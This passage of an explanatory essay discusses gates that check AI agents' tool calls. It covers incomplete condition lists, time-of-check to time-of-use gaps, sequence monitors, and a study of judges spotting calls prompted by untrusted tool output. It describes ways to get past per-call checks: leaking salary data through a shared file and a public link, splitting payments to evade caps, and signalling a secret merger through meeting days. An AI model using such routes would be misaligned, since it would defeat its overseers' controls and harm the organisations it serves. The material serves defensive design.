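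Ray ran a similar comparison with software agents. In each of 123 pairs, the tool call and the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that reads only the call can do no better than chance. When Ray added the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion scored 50%. The judges needed the source to tell the calls apart, but the smaller ones made little or no use of it.

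### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

The robot cell had only two conditions, but the conditions for a rule such as "pay only if the payment is acceptable" have no obvious end. A payment may match its invoice and still be wrong because another department paid the same invoice yesterday, or because the supplier's account now belongs to a thief. Each exception could be added to the gate as a new condition, but somebody could then think of another.

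John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. His example was a rule for when a rowing boat can be used to cross a river. The boat must have oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, it must not leak, and so on, until the rule is almost impossible to use and still incomplete.

An organisation can avoid the problem of an incomplete list when it decides the conditions itself. The airline's four grounds for cancellation are complete because the airline has declared that no others count, but a cancellation that meets them could still be harmful for some other reason.

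Listing the forbidden actions is difficult too. Schneider discusses a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including some deep inside the system. A gate that blocks email but allows uploads doesn't enforce the rule.

McCarthy's own reply was to let a program assume that things are normal unless it has information to the contrary. Someone planning to cross a river by boat assumes the boat is sound, and changes the plan after finding a hole. Logicians developed several systems for this kind of reasoning, in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions. It suits planning but gives a gate less protection, because assuming normality lets an action through when an unknown exception applies. Even if the gate later withdraws its conclusion, it cannot take back a payment it has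 already allowed.

Another reply is to treat the unlisted exceptions as a small probability. If 100,000 similar payments have produced 20 unexpected problems, a company can estimate the risk that the next payment will go wrong without naming the cause. This works well for accidents that happen at a steady rate, but badly against attackers, because they look for exceptions that the gate leaves out and can invent new tricks that past frequencies don't reflect.

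Engineers often change the surroundings so that fewer exceptions can arise. Rail operators fence their tracks, and a bank can restrict an agent to saved payees. An organisation can also make actions reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay, so that an unlisted problem does less damage if someone notices it in time.

These measures are useful, but none makes the list of conditions complete. It seems more realistic to treat a gate's conditions as necessary but not sufficient. A gate that checks for duplicate invoices can prevent duplicate payments, which is useful even though it doesn't establish that the payment is wise. Muro's *After ‘Allow’* cites similar guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive that issuing a permit for dangerous work does not by itself make the job safe.

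### Conditions that change after the check

Even a complete and correct check can be out of date by the time the action runs. Muro describes an agent that prepares a $42,000 payment to a supplier. The invoice matches the order, the account is verified, and the gate allows the payment. Three minutes later, the company places the supplier under fraud review. Two minutes after that, the payment reaches the front of the queue and goes out.

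A precondition may stop holding between the check and the action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The most direct remedy is to check again just before acting, which shortens the gap. Suppose a fraud review starts at a random moment, on average once in 1,000 days for each supplier. A review will then start during a five-minute gap for about one payment in 288,000. With a gap of a hundredth of a second, the figure falls to about one in nine billion. A short gap protects less well against deliberate changes than accidental ones, because an attacker who can choose the moment may still succeed.

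Several other remedies close the gap or limit its effects.

- **Combine the check and the action.** A database can make them a single step, so that no other program can change the record in between. A broker's servers need this when they share an order cap. It is harder to arrange when the fraud record is in one company's system and the payment runs in another's.
- **Hold the condition in place.** A railway interlocking does this when it locks the points. A company can't always do the same, since it wouldn't want a payment in progress to prevent a fraud review.
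- **Make the action conditional.** The gate attaches the version number of the record that it read, and the payment system refuses to pay if the number has changed.
- **Let permission expire.** An approval that lasts 30 seconds can't authorise a payment after five minutes, although the facts may still change within those 30 seconds.

Using a version number for the whole supplier record would cause many false blocks, because a new postal address would stop the payment just as a fraud review would. Muro therefore recommends recording which facts the decision depended on and which of them must remain true until the action takes effect. For the supplier, these might include the fraud status and the payment account, but not the address or the chief executive's name.

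Muro also argues that the company should decide in advance what happens if the gate can't reach the fraud system at the last moment, instead of leaving the agent to improvise. Holding the payment is probably best if it can wait an hour.

Queues create the same problem for Ray's revocation rule. Suppose the gate allows an email at 11:59, the user revokes access at noon, and the mail server sends the email at 12:01. If the rule applies to when an email is sent, the assistant has broken it, even though the gate's decision was correct at the time. To prevent this, the gate must either control the queue or check each email as it leaves.

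Some conditions must also remain true while the action is running. The robot's cell needs to stay closed and empty until the robot stops, so a check at the start is not enough. If the door can open while the robot is running, the gate must either lock it before the robot starts or be able to stop the robot before anyone reaches it.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A gate that checks each call separately can allow every step of a plan whose result breaks the rules. Suppose a company forbids its agents from publishing salary data. An agent works for a manager who is allowed to read salaries, and it makes four calls.

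| Call | Checked separately | Checked with a record of earlier calls |
|---|---|---|
| Read the salary file | Allowed, since the manager may read it | Allow |
| Save a summary as notes.txt in a shared folder | Allowed, since staff may write there | Allow, and mark notes.txt as confidential |
| Create a public link to notes.txt | Allowed, since the file isn't on the confidential list | Block |
| Email the link to an outside address | Allowed, since the email has no attachment | Allow, but the link does not exist |

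The gate in the last column enforces a rule over a sequence of actions. Schneider gives the simplest example, the rule against sending messages after reading a file. The gate has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads any file, and from then on blocks every message. It needs only one bit of memory but blocks harmless messages, including one to the manager who asked for the summary. Marking individual files takes more memory but causes fewer false blocks.

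The gate also has to handle these steps in the opposite order. If the agent creates a public link to an empty folder and then saves the summary there, a check on new links will find nothing wrong. The gate should instead check who could read the salary data after each proposed action, which would block whichever step comes second, the link or the save.

Limits on totals have similar gaps. A cap of $500 per recipient per day still lets an agent pay $10,000 in one day across 20 recipients, or $15,000 to one recipient over 30 days. The company can add a cap across all recipients and a monthly cap. Each new cap blocks one way of splitting payments to avoid the limit, provided that payments from all agents and sessions count toward the same total.

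Schneider showed that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once, so adding a gate never weakens the others. But the gates may still miss the result that matters if none of their rules describes it, and each extra gate can wrongly block more actions.

As the rules multiply, the company may want a program that checks them in advance, for instance to see whether a certain rule could ever block anything. Ray shows that whether such a program can exist depends on how the rules count. If the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, and can test whether each is zero, no program can answer the question for every set of rules. Such counters can imitate any computer program, so the question becomes whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no general method can decide. For simpler rules, including daily caps whose totals only rise and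 the rule on revoked access, a program can always find the answer, though it may take a very long time in the worst case. Even when the rules can't be fully checked in advance, the gate can still decide each individual call.

Some violations can't be detected from a single sequence of actions. Suppose an assistant arranges meetings for a company that is secretly planning a merger. It offers outsiders Tuesday if the merger is going ahead and Wednesday if it isn't. An email offering Tuesday looks harmless, and it reveals the secret only because the assistant would otherwise have offered Wednesday. Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce the rule "reveal nothing about the merger" exactly, because it observes what the program did, not what it would have done with different data. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the assistant from emailing outsiders after it reads a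 secret document. That would stop the leak but also block emails that reveal nothing.
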